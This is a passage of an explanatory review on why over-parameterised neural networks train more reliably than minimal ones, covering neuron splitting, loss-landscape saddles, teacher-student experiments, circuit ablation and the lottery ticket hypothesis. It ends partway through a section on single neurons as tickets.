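# Why over-parameterised networks can outperform small ones on simple tasks, and what this means for interpreting them

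## The question, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a function built from many small computing units called neurons. It is over-parameterised when it has more neurons, or more adjustable numbers, than it needs. For a simple task, a person can often write down a network of a few neurons that performs it perfectly. But when a computer has to find the numbers by training, a network several times larger usually learns the task more reliably, and the computation tends to be spread over many of its neurons. This complicates mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by finding the parts responsible for a behaviour and working out what they compute.

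### A network small enough to check by hand

A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Perhaps the most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so relu(z) = max(z, 0). Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. The simplest useful network has one hidden layer between the inputs and the output, and its output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' values. The network's parameters are its weights and biases.

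XOR ("exclusive or") is a good task to try this on. It takes two binary inputs and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. This can be shown for a ReLU neuron using z(a,b), its weighted sum plus bias on the input (a,b). For any weights, z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(0,1) + z(1,0), because each side contains each weight once and the bias twice. To output XOR, the neuron would need both sums on the right to equal 1 and both sums on the left to be 0 or less. The right side would then be 2 and the left side at most 0, so the two sides could not be equal.

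Two hidden neurons are enough. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution that they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | relu(x₁ + x₂) | relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The first neuron's value is the number of ones in the input. The second neuron stays at 0 unless both inputs are 1, and then its output weight of −2 cancels the count. The network has nine parameters, including the output bias, which is 0 here.

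In practice, training sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A common loss is half the average squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Suppose every parameter of the XOR network is right except the second output weight, which is −1 instead of −2. The network then gives 1 on the input (1,1) where it should give 0, and the loss over the four inputs is 1/8. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 1/4, so raising the weight would raise the loss. Gradient descent therefore lowers the weight by the slope times a chosen step size. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to −1.25, then to about −1.44, and so on towards −2. The gradient is the list of such slopes, one for each parameter.

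That case was easy because only one of the nine weights was wrong. From a random start, all nine have to move at once, and gradient descent can end at a local minimum, where no small step lowers the loss, with the loss still well above zero. So even when a small network can represent a solution, gradient descent may not find it. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from this distinction.

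### More than the task needs, more than the data need

"Over-parameterised" has two meanings, and arguments about large networks often switch between them. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a network that is wider than it has to be to represent a given function. The paper separates this from the broader usage, which compares the number of parameters with the number of training examples. In that broader sense, an over-parameterised network could fit its training examples with fewer weights.

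The XOR network is over-parameterised in the data sense but not in the task sense, because it has nine parameters and only four examples, yet needs all its neurons. A network with eight hidden neurons, trained on ten thousand examples made by adding a little random noise to the four inputs, is over-parameterised only in the task sense. It has 33 parameters, far fewer than its examples, but four times the neurons that the task needs. Worries about memorising mostly concern the data sense, while the question of why anyone should train a larger network than the task requires concerns the task sense.

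A proof gives the smallest network size sufficient for XOR, but for most tasks nobody knows this size. Researchers therefore use a teacher, a network with fixed weights that labels the data, and a student, a second network that trains on those labels. If the teacher has M hidden neurons, none of them redundant, then M neurons are enough by construction, and a student with N neurons is over-parameterised for the task by the ratio N/M. *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression. Demystifying the Overparametrization Phenomena* (2020) uses this setup specifically to define the size a network must exceed to count as over-parameterised. The setup also gives a clean test of success. Sandbrink and colleagues train many students from different random starts on one teacher and measure the share whose loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸, which in effect means the share that copied the teacher exactly.

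Results from this arrangement may not apply to every task or every teacher. Sareen and colleagues argue that it loses little generality, since a wide enough network can represent any target function. But the theorems behind this argument guarantee a close approximation, not always an exact match, so a real task may have no definite smallest network size. Many studies also draw the teacher's weights at random, and Sandbrink and colleagues found that students' success rates differ markedly between teachers of the same size, depending on how similar the teacher's neurons are to one another. A result about "a teacher with four neurons" may therefore hold for only some such teachers.

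### Splitting a neuron

There is a simple way to make a network larger without changing what it computes. Take one hidden neuron with output weight a, make two copies of it with the same input weights and the same bias, and give the copies the output weights g·a and (1 − g)·a. The copies always have equal values, so their contributions add up to the old one:

g·a·relu(z) + (1 − g)·a·relu(z) = a·relu(z)

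This is neuron splitting. Applied to the second neuron of the XOR network it gives

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2g · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2(1 − g) · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

On the input (1,1) the output is 2 − 2g − 2(1 − g) = 0, as before, and on the other three inputs both copies are at 0. The value of g makes no difference. Sareen and colleagues give even shares of 1/2 and 1/2 and uneven ones of 0.9 and 0.1 as examples, but g = 3 would do as well, with output weights of −6 and 4. One network with two hidden neurons has thus become a whole line of networks with three, all computing the same function. (The extra neurons also change the landscape that gradient descent has to cross, including what happens at local minima, and the next section turns to that.)

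Sareen and colleagues describe other ways to add neurons to a network without changing its output. A new neuron can have any input weights if its output weight is zero. With ReLU, one can also replace a neuron with two copies, each with half the original input weights and bias but the full output weight. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) proves that a related split, which rescales the input weights of each copy, also preserves the output of deeper networks.

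The splitting can continue past three neurons. Fifty copies of the first XOR neuron, each with output weight 0.02, and fifty copies of the second, each with −0.04, compute XOR exactly. A simple function can therefore have a small implementation or a large one, and we can't tell from the simplicity of the task alone which of them a trained network contains. The algebra shows only that large implementations exist, so we need experiments to find out whether training produces anything like them.

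### Circuits and ablation

Interpretability researchers describe a network as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that they think produces a behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two lines of circuit research. One traces how a network reaches its answer on a single input. The other, which matters more here, looks for the smallest set of components sufficient to reproduce a whole behaviour.

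Papers define a circuit in slightly different ways. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, describes it as the small mechanism that the model actually uses, while the rest stays largely irrelevant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines it more weakly, as a sparse subset of the model that recovers much of the full model's performance when researchers preserve it under a stated procedure. The first definition is a claim about what the network does, whereas a subset could meet the second even if the network also relies on much outside it.

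To find out what depends on a component, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its activity with something uninformative and look at the output. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over a set of inputs, or its value on another input. Setting the second XOR neuron to zero gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, while setting it to its average, 1/4, gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Both replacements break XOR, but they produce different errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that in large networks, zeros can push the model far from any state it normally occupies, with effects unrelated to the component's role. *CircuitKIT* notes that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

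Two tests of a proposed circuit follow from this. Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates everything outside the circuit and computes

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

so that a perfect circuit gets 1. Completeness asks whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. On the same scale, what remains after ablating a perfect circuit should score 0.

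It is fairly natural to hope that a network trained on a simple task will use only a small circuit to perform it. If two neurons can do XOR, then perhaps a large network trained on XOR uses only a handful and leaves the others idle. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) identify a key assumption of the field, that a simpler algorithm explains the network's behaviour and a sparse subset of the network runs it. In support of this assumption, they cite pruning studies, in which researchers delete much of a network with little loss of accuracy. They also point out that a larger network might need a smaller fraction of itself for the task, or might instead give researchers more places to find a candidate explanation. A small circuit is attractive in practice because a person can read five neurons and check what they do, much as a programmer would check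 source code recovered from a compiled program.

In the network of a hundred neurons, ablating any single copy of the second neuron, by setting it to zero, changes the output on (1,1) by 0.04. An investigator who tested one neuron at a time might decide that none of them mattered, though together they produce the whole output. If the investigator instead keeps one copy of each kind and sets the other ninety-eight to zero, the remaining pair outputs 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0, which is XOR scaled down to a fiftieth. This pair and the 2,499 others like it would badly fail a test of whether the outputs match, but pass a test of only whether the right inputs get the larger output.

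### Three questions

Why do larger networks learn better? Sareen and colleagues state as a general finding that over-parameterised networks train faster and reach better final performance than smaller ones, even when a much smaller network could represent the target. Since the small network is expressive enough, the explanation has to lie in training. Extra width is not always sufficient, though, and Sandbrink and colleagues cite "hard" teacher networks that students twice as wide rarely match.

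A network with spare capacity could memorise its training examples one by one and fail on new ones, and some networks do this for a while. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 1,200 sequences of thirty binary digits, where the answer depended only on whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones. At first the network fitted the training sequences by using all thirty digits, and its answers on new sequences were no better than chance. Later, under a penalty on large weights, it came to rely on the first three. Why does a network with spare capacity not keep using the memorised answers?

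The third question is why the solution stays spread out once the network has found it. In teacher-student experiments, students often do something that resembles splitting. In one over-parameterised case in *Dynamics of Meta-learning Representation in the Teacher-student Scenario* (2024), two student neurons learned each teacher neuron. *Neural networks* (2023) reports that several student neurons can specialise, sometimes weakly, to the same teacher neuron, and that the student becomes more accurate by combining them. The improvement depends on the student being able to adjust its output weights. If those are fixed, only as many student neurons as the teacher has can help, and the rest add noise. Spreading the solution across neurons can therefore improve a network, so it is harder to dismiss as a leftover from training. It also differs from superposition, in which a network represents more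 features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere.

The sections below take these questions in the order they arose. Each dated section starts with the result that raised its question and follows the question to the present.

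## Before 2018: the smallest sufficient network is hard to train

In the 1980s and 1990s, the usual advice was to choose the smallest network that fits the training examples. The reasoning came from curve fitting. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so a hundred noisy points determine it well, while a polynomial with a hundred coefficients can pass through every point and swing wildly in between. Each extra weight in a network is likewise another number that the examples have to determine. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989), Baum and Haussler quantified this for networks of threshold units, which output 1 when their weighted sum is high enough and 0 otherwise. If such a network has W weights and fits its examples well, roughly W/ε examples (times a logarithmic factor) are enough to keep its error rate on new ones below ε. This became a rule of thumb of ten examples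 per weight for an error rate of 10%.

The argument concerns over-parameterisation in the data sense, and it assumes that training will find the good fit. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi tested that assumption in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (1996), using a task whose best possible training error they knew. In some cases, networks larger than the task needed ended with lower error on both the training examples and new ones, and no network reached the best possible solution. A network of just the sufficient size could have represented the best fit, so if it ended with a higher training error than a larger one, training had failed to find the best weights.

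### A theorem about three neurons

There was already a theoretical reason to expect small networks to be hard to train. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest considered a network with two hidden threshold units and one threshold output unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights correctly classifies every example in a given labelled list. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide this for every list in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

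So no training method could be fast and reliable on all tasks, even for a network of three neurons. But the theorem is about the worst case. The difficult lists encode other hard problems, and a natural task such as XOR may be easy. The theorem also doesn't describe gradient descent, which cannot train threshold units because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often a small ReLU network gets stuck on an ordinary task.

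### One neuron more

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, ran such an experiment in about the simplest setting available. The teacher and student each add up the outputs of ReLU neurons, with no biases and every output weight fixed at 1. The teacher has k neurons and the student has n. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and Safran and Shamir used a formula for the exact average loss over them, so a shortage of data could not have caused any failure.

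For each pair of sizes up to 20, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts until the gradient was practically zero. If the loss was still well above zero, they used a computer-assisted proof to check whether a true local minimum lay next to the stopping point. For some of these pairs, the table gives the share of runs that ended at a confirmed bad minimum.

| Teacher neurons k | Student with k neurons | Student with k + 1 neurons |
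|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no bad minimum at any size they tried. With one extra neuron (right-hand column), failure almost disappears for a teacher of twelve neurons, but half the runs still fail for a teacher of nineteen. Two extra neurons may well stop being enough for teachers somewhere beyond 20 neurons, a question they leave open.

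Three of the thousand six-neuron students got stuck, all at the same point except for the numbering of their neurons. Five of the six neurons had each nearly copied a different teacher neuron, with a weight of 0.99 where the teacher has 1. Each also had a weight of 0.31 in the direction of the remaining teacher neuron. The sixth student neuron should have copied that one, but its weight in that direction was −0.60, so it pointed away. Together, the other five roughly approximated the missing neuron, and any small change to this arrangement raises the loss.

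These minima are "bad" only by a strict standard. The loss at this one is 0.025, while always guessing the teacher's average output would give about 1.02, so the stuck student has removed over 97% of that baseline loss. That might be good enough for an engineer, but training has clearly failed to recover the mechanism that produced the data, because one of the teacher's six neurons has no counterpart in the student.

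### How a split opens a way down

Almost two decades before this experiment, Fukumizu and Amari had published work that offers an explanation of why one more neuron helps so much. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999), they worked out what happens to the points of zero gradient when a network gets wider, mainly by using neuron splitting.

Suppose a narrow network sits at a local minimum. Write r for its error on an input x (its output minus the correct answer), and take one hidden neuron with output weight a, input weights w and activation function σ. Two kinds of slope involve this neuron:

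- for the output weight: the average of r · σ(w·x)
- for the i-th input weight: a times the average of r · σ′(w·x) · xᵢ

The slopes for the neuron's output weight and input weights are both zero because the network is at a minimum. Suppose we split the neuron into two copies with the same input weights, and give them shares g and 1 − g of its output weight. This leaves r unchanged on every input. The slope for each copy's output weight is the same average as before, and the slopes for the copies' input weights are g and 1 − g times the old ones, so all of them are still zero. This holds for every g, so the single minimum of the narrow network becomes a line of zero-gradient points in the wider one.

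What can change is whether these points are still minima, because two copies can move apart and a single neuron can't. A small example shows the effect. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be standard normal, let the correct answer be x₁² + ½x₂², and let the neurons square their weighted sum instead of applying ReLU. A student with one neuron cannot produce both terms separately. The best it can do is 7/6 · x₁², which ignores x₂ and leaves a loss of 1/3. Split the neuron evenly and tilt the copies in opposite directions by an amount d:

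½(c·x₁ + d·x₂)² + ½(c·x₁ − d·x₂)² = c²x₁² + d²x₂²

With c² = 7/6 and d = 0, this is the old network. Any small nonzero d adds some of the missing x₂² term and lowers the loss. The old minimum is now a saddle, and gradient descent can continue from it to c = 1 and d² = ½, where the loss is zero. The copies must start slightly different, because copies that are identical in every respect receive identical gradients and never separate.

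Uneven shares can give the opposite result. With g = 3, the output weights are 3 and −2, and the corresponding tilt gives

3(c·x₁ + 2d·x₂)² − 2(c·x₁ + 3d·x₂)² = c²x₁² − 6d²x₂²

This takes the output further from the correct answer. No other small change lowers the loss either, so this part of the line still consists of local minima. They are flat because g can vary without changing the loss. In general, when the copies separate in some direction, the loss changes by g(1 − g) times a curvature that depends on the direction and on the narrow network's minimum. If that curvature is negative in some directions and positive in others, separating the copies in a suitable direction lowers the loss for every g except 0 and 1. If it has the same sign in every direction, separating them lowers the loss only on one part of the line.

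Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, call the new downhill directions "escape dimensions" and give an example. Their teacher has four neurons and two inputs. A student with three neurons trains on it and settles at a local minimum with a loss of about 0.0001. They then repeat the run from the same starting weights, but first split the third neuron into two copies with almost equal output weights. The four-neuron student initially follows the smaller one's path closely, and its loss curve flattens near the level where the smaller student stopped. The copies then move apart as the tiny difference between them grows, and all four neurons converge to the teacher's.

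This example illustrates the mechanism well, but it is only part of the case for extra width. Matching this teacher takes four neurons, so the three-neuron student could never have reached zero loss, and the split only brought it up to the sufficient size. The same is true of the squaring example above. But Fukumizu and Amari's algebra applies equally to a bad minimum of a network that is already large enough. According to Martinelli and colleagues, later work has extended it to deeper networks, where the neuron can be added to any layer.

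ReLU needs separate treatment because the curvature argument requires a smooth function, and ReLU's slope jumps at zero. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) returned to the teacher with perpendicular neurons and proved that splitting a suitable neuron turns any bad minimum into a saddle point from which the loss can decrease, provided the lengths of the weight vectors at the minimum meet a technical condition. Their experiments support this condition, but they do not prove that it always holds.

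They also found that extra neurons do not make every part of the landscape simpler. When student and teacher have equal sizes, the perfect solutions are isolated points, one for each way of numbering the neurons, and the loss around each is bowl-shaped. With even one extra neuron, the perfect solutions form a continuum, and the loss near almost all of them is no longer bowl-shaped. In every perfect solution, each student neuron points in the direction of one teacher neuron and supplies a share of it, and the shares for each teacher neuron add up to 1. A share can be 0, so the continuum includes solutions that leave the extra neurons idle and solutions that use them all.

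### Counting solutions and saddles

Splitting neurons multiplies perfect solutions as well as saddles, and in the following example the perfect solutions multiply faster. Suppose a task needs four neurons, and the three-neuron network has a single bad minimum, apart from renumbering its neurons. A wider student inherits one family of zero-gradient points from that minimum for each way of assigning its neurons to the three old ones, with at least one assigned to each. It also has one family of perfect solutions for each such assignment to the four neurons of the true solution. There are 36 inherited families and 24 perfect ones at width four, 150 and 240 at width five, and 540 and 1,560 at width six.

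A full count must also include the points inherited from even narrower networks, and solutions in which some neurons cancel out or contribute nothing. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues made this count in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021). According to Martinelli and colleagues' summary, families of perfect solutions outnumber families of inherited saddles once the network is more than about 1.5 times as wide as the task requires.

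A count of families is weak evidence about training because it doesn't measure how many random starts lead to each family. It also doesn't explain Safran and Shamir's result that students with 18 neurons never got stuck when learning from a teacher with 16. The ratio of student to teacher neurons was only about 1.1, well within the range where inherited saddles are still the majority. A more likely explanation is that gradient descent could find a way down from most of those saddles.

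### The Game of Life

A teacher with perpendicular neurons is an artificial target. *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) instead uses Conway's Game of Life, whose rules a person can learn in a minute. The game is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours out of eight becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

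Springer and Kenyon wrote down a network that computes this rule exactly. With N for the number of live neighbours, and C equal to 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it is dead, its core is

next state = relu( relu(N + C − 2) − 10 · relu(N + C/10 − 3) )

| N | C | relu(N + C − 2) | relu(N + C/10 − 3) | next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
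| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first inner neuron responds when the patch contains enough live cells, and the second switches the output off when there are too many. The cell itself counts for a tenth of a point, which distinguishes it from its neighbours. The network applies the same weights at every position on the board, so it needs only 25, including those in a final unit that pushes the result towards 0 or 1. No ordinary feedforward ReLU network of this kind can do it with fewer layers or neurons, although a reviewer pointed out a smaller solution with a different activation function.

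They then trained 64 networks of this shape from random starts, each on a million randomly generated boards. Three of them (about 4.7%) learned the rule. When they made the hidden layers three times as wide, for a total of 85 weights, more than half the networks learned it. Networks predicting two steps ahead needed four times the minimal width to reach the same success rate. For three steps or more, even 24 times the minimal width was not enough. The results at three, four and five steps followed no clear order, and Springer and Kenyon could not say why.

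Boards almost never repeated during training, and 85 weights are very few compared with a million boards of 1,024 cells each. The wider networks were over-parameterised for the task but had far too few weights to memorise the data, so their advantage did not come from storing examples.

The minimal network was also sensitive to its starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took starting weights from which training had succeeded, flipped the sign of one at random, and trained again. About 20% of these runs failed, and more than half failed with four to six signs flipped. When they flipped one sign in a finished solution and resumed training, around 90% of the networks failed to recover. Springer and Kenyon read these results as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis, discussed in the next section, but a loss landscape with many places to get stuck and few regions that lead to a solution would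 produce the same pattern.

Success depended on the share of live cells on each board as well as on network size. In the main experiment, this share varied from board to board. When Springer and Kenyon fixed it at 35%, the minimal network's success rate rose to 14%. They suggest that boards of about this density contain more cells with two or three live neighbours, which are the deciding cases.

Later studies varied other parts of the set-up. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) kept the minimal network and never succeeded in training it to predict three or more steps. It also mentions, without giving numbers, similar behaviour under genetic algorithms and other methods that don't use backpropagation, so the difficulty may not be specific to gradient descent. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty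 to the activation function. The correct output rises and then falls as the number of live neighbours grows. A ReLU's output never falls as its input grows, so producing that shape takes more than one ReLU.

### Where extra width does not help

Training can still take a long time to escape after a minimum has been turned into a saddle. The gradient is small near a saddle, and if the way down slopes only gently, the loss may hardly change for many steps. Fukumizu and Amari had already warned that their lines of zero-gradient points could cause such plateaus. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, studied a model from Fukumizu and Amari's work under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at each step. In this model, the randomness made learning much slower than with exact gradients, because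 parts of the region where neurons duplicate one another attracted the training path.

Some bad minima survive any amount of widening. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU neurons, with weight vectors at 0°, 150° and 240°. They proved that the loss landscape contains a bad local minimum for every student width from three upwards. They found their proofs with substantial help from AI systems and verified them with the proof checker Lean. As in the account above, the curvature that governs one student neuron at the three-neuron minimum is positive, so if that neuron splits into any number of copies with positive shares, separating the copies raises the loss.

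This means that adding neurons does not always turn bad minima into saddles. The result is consistent with Safran and colleagues' theorem, which assumes perpendicular teacher neurons in addition to the condition on lengths. The proof shows only that the minimum exists, so a wide student might very rarely reach it.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found that adding a skip connection to both student and teacher can remove such minima. This connection passes a weighted sum of the inputs straight to the output. With it, if the teacher's weight vectors all lie in one plane and its output weights are positive, a student at least as wide as the teacher has no bad minimum where the student's output weights are all non-negative. For plain networks with two inputs, they proved that at any point of zero gradient where all the student's output weights are positive, its neurons point in at most twice as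 many different directions as the teacher has neurons. At such a point, if the student had a thousand neurons and the teacher three, the student's neurons would share at most six directions.

How much width is enough also depends on the teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues compared three kinds. The first has the most dissimilar neurons, with weight vectors spread as far apart as possible and half the output weights negative. The second, the standard kind, has random weight vectors. The third has the most similar neurons, with weight vectors in one narrow cone and equal output weights. In almost every setting, students succeeded most often on the first kind and least often on the third. The ranking was similar with two smooth activation functions in place of ReLU. Students succeeded less often as the teacher gained neurons and more often as the number of inputs grew. Safran and Shamir's finding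 that two extra neurons suffice was for teachers with perpendicular weight vectors, so we should not expect it to hold for teachers whose neurons resemble one another.

The two extremes also tend to fail in different ways. A ReLU neuron has a kink, where its output changes from flat to sloping. If training pushes the kink outside the range of the data, the neuron either outputs zero on every example or is linear across all of them, and it may never recover. Sandbrink and colleagues found more of these out-of-bounds failures when the teacher neurons were similar. With dissimilar teacher neurons, students more often got stuck with every kink still inside the data. In a two-neuron version, for instance, both student neurons could converge on the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. Sandbrink and colleagues substantially raised success rates for all three kinds of teacher, without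 adding neurons, by making the output weights learn faster or the hidden neurons' biases learn more slowly.

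## 2018: the lottery ticket explanation and how it has fared

Since about 1990, researchers had been pruning trained networks, often deleting over 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. Training only the remaining weights from the beginning would take less computation, but when researchers gave a pruned network new random weights and retrained it, it was usually less accurate than the original. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) identified starting weights from which pruned networks could be trained without this loss of accuracy. This finding led to a popular explanation of why large networks train more reliably than small ones.

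### Train, prune, rewind, retrain

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a large network random starting weights and record them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights closest to zero, for example the smallest 20% in each layer.
4. Rewind each surviving weight to its recorded starting value, and train the smaller network.

Repeating the last two steps removes more weights, leaving about 21% of the original number after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. Frankle and Carbin call the resulting sparse network a winning ticket if it trains for no more steps than the original network and is at least as accurate on new examples.

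They first tried this on a network with two hidden layers and 266,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy was highest with 13.5% left, just over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% were left.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's connections but drew new random starting weights. These networks learned more slowly as pruning increased. Their accuracy fell below the original network's with 21% of the weights left, whereas the tickets' accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9% were left. The connections alone therefore could not explain a ticket's success.

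The gains were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Tickets from three convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the originals and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate. The control was less clear-cut here because, after moderate pruning, two of the three networks kept or improved their accuracy with new random weights. The choice of connections therefore accounted for part of the gain.

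### Hypothesis and conjecture

The lottery ticket hypothesis says that a large network with random starting weights contains a sparse part (the "ticket") that can match the whole network when trained alone from those weights. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that many empirical and theoretical studies support it, but that finding tickets still takes a lot of computation and researchers lack an agreed experimental standard. The standard method for finding a ticket is to train the large network first, usually many times over.

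Frankle and Carbin also offered a conjecture, which they labelled untested, that large networks train well because gradient descent finds a well-initialised subset of the weights and trains it. A larger network has more subsets, so it is more likely to contain a good one, just as someone who buys more lottery tickets is more likely to win. The experiments above support the hypothesis but don't test this explanation, because a sparse part could learn the task alone without being the reason the whole network learned it.

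Martinelli and colleagues collected more than 30 statements of the lottery explanation from papers, blog posts and lecture slides, some of which present the conjecture as an established result. They quote Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote in a 2020 blog post that training reinforces a subnetwork that is already decent at the task and dampens the others. He later added a note expressing doubts. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues suggested as one possibility that circuits form in a similar way, with training reinforcing the circuits that reduce the loss and suppressing the useless ones.

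The lottery ticket explanation encouraged the hope of finding small circuits, because if training picks one small subnetwork and suppresses everything else, an interpretability researcher only has to find that subnetwork.

Even a winning ticket may be too large to interpret. In the digit network, 3.6% of the weights is still about 9,600. Frankle and Carbin also removed individual weights, not whole neurons, so a very sparse ticket can still use a large share of the neurons.

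Finding a small part that performs a task is also weak evidence that the full network relies on that part, if the search can delete any part of the network. Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that a sufficiently large random network contains subnetworks that perform well before any training. Such a search can therefore find a working subnetwork even in an untrained network, whose output as a whole is useless.

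### Testing the conjecture

The lottery explanation assumes that a network containing a winning ticket will succeed whatever its other weights are, and that different tickets win or lose more or less independently. Martinelli and colleagues tested both assumptions.

For the first test, Martinelli and colleagues trained 100 students with four neurons on a teacher with four ReLU neurons and two inputs. Seven students copied the teacher exactly. They took the starting weights of these seven, added a fifth neuron with random weights, and trained the enlarged networks, using 30 different random neurons for each ticket. If a winning ticket were sufficient, all the runs should have succeeded, but only about 65% did. That is still well above the 7% of four-neuron students that succeeded, though some of the difference may come from the extra width.

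A fifth neuron can do harm because it changes the network's error, which affects the gradient for every weight. From the first step, the other four neurons therefore get different gradients than they did when they trained without it. The network also can't reach zero loss until the fifth neuron either contributes nothing or produces part of the output that another neuron would otherwise produce.

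These tickets were complete four-neuron networks, so Martinelli and colleagues also tested tickets found by pruning, in one of Frankle and Carbin's CIFAR-10 networks. They restored a random selection of the deleted connections. To interfere with the ticket as much as possible, they adjusted the new weights until the ticket's first gradient pointed in nearly the opposite direction to its gradient without those connections. They then trained the enlarged networks normally. These networks ended up less accurate than the tickets alone at all but the most extreme levels of pruning, where the added capacity seems to have outweighed the interference.

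This shows that a ticket's success is not guaranteed, but nobody starts a network with weights chosen to sabotage part of it. When Martinelli and colleagues gave the restored connections ordinary random weights instead, the networks did as well as the tickets or slightly better. They point out, correctly, that one counterexample refutes a general claim of sufficiency, but the control suggests that CIFAR-10 tickets usually still succeed when the weights around them are random. The teacher-student result does more damage to the claim because the neuron that spoiled those runs was random.

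The third test concerned the number of tickets. Suppose a four-neuron student fails with probability p. If a wider network contains N independent four-neuron subsets, and one good subset is enough, the network fails with probability at most p^N. A network with four neurons has one such subset, one with five has 5, and one with eight has (8 · 7 · 6 · 5)/(4 · 3 · 2 · 1) = 70. The table uses p = 1/2 for illustration. Its last two columns use milder counts that Martinelli and colleagues also considered. In one, each neuron succeeds or fails independently and the network needs four successes. In the other, only groups that share no neurons count as separate tickets.

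| Width | Four-neuron subsets | Failure, independent subsets | Failure, independent neurons | Failure, separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% | 18% | 50% |
| 8 | 70 | about 1 in 10²¹ | 0.4% | 25% |

To compare such predictions with real failure rates, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 students at each width from four to seven on another four-neuron teacher. Failures became rarer with width, but far more slowly than if the subsets were independent. This is unsurprising, since any two of the five subsets at width five share three neurons. The measured rates fell between the two milder predictions. Four widths and one teacher are not enough to establish the shape of the curve, and Martinelli and colleagues don't offer a formula for it. They attribute the benefit of width to added neurons turning minima into saddles, which does not by itself predict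 how often training fails.

### Single neurons as tickets

The lottery explanation holds up better when the tickets are single neurons. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) studies a noisy version of XOR with inputs in four clusters. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin are labelled 1, and the other two, at right angles to them, are labelled 0. These directions are hidden among a very large number of irrelevant ones. Four hidden neurons are enough if each aligns with a different cluster centre. If two of the four align with the same centre, one cluster has no neuron and the network can't solve the task.

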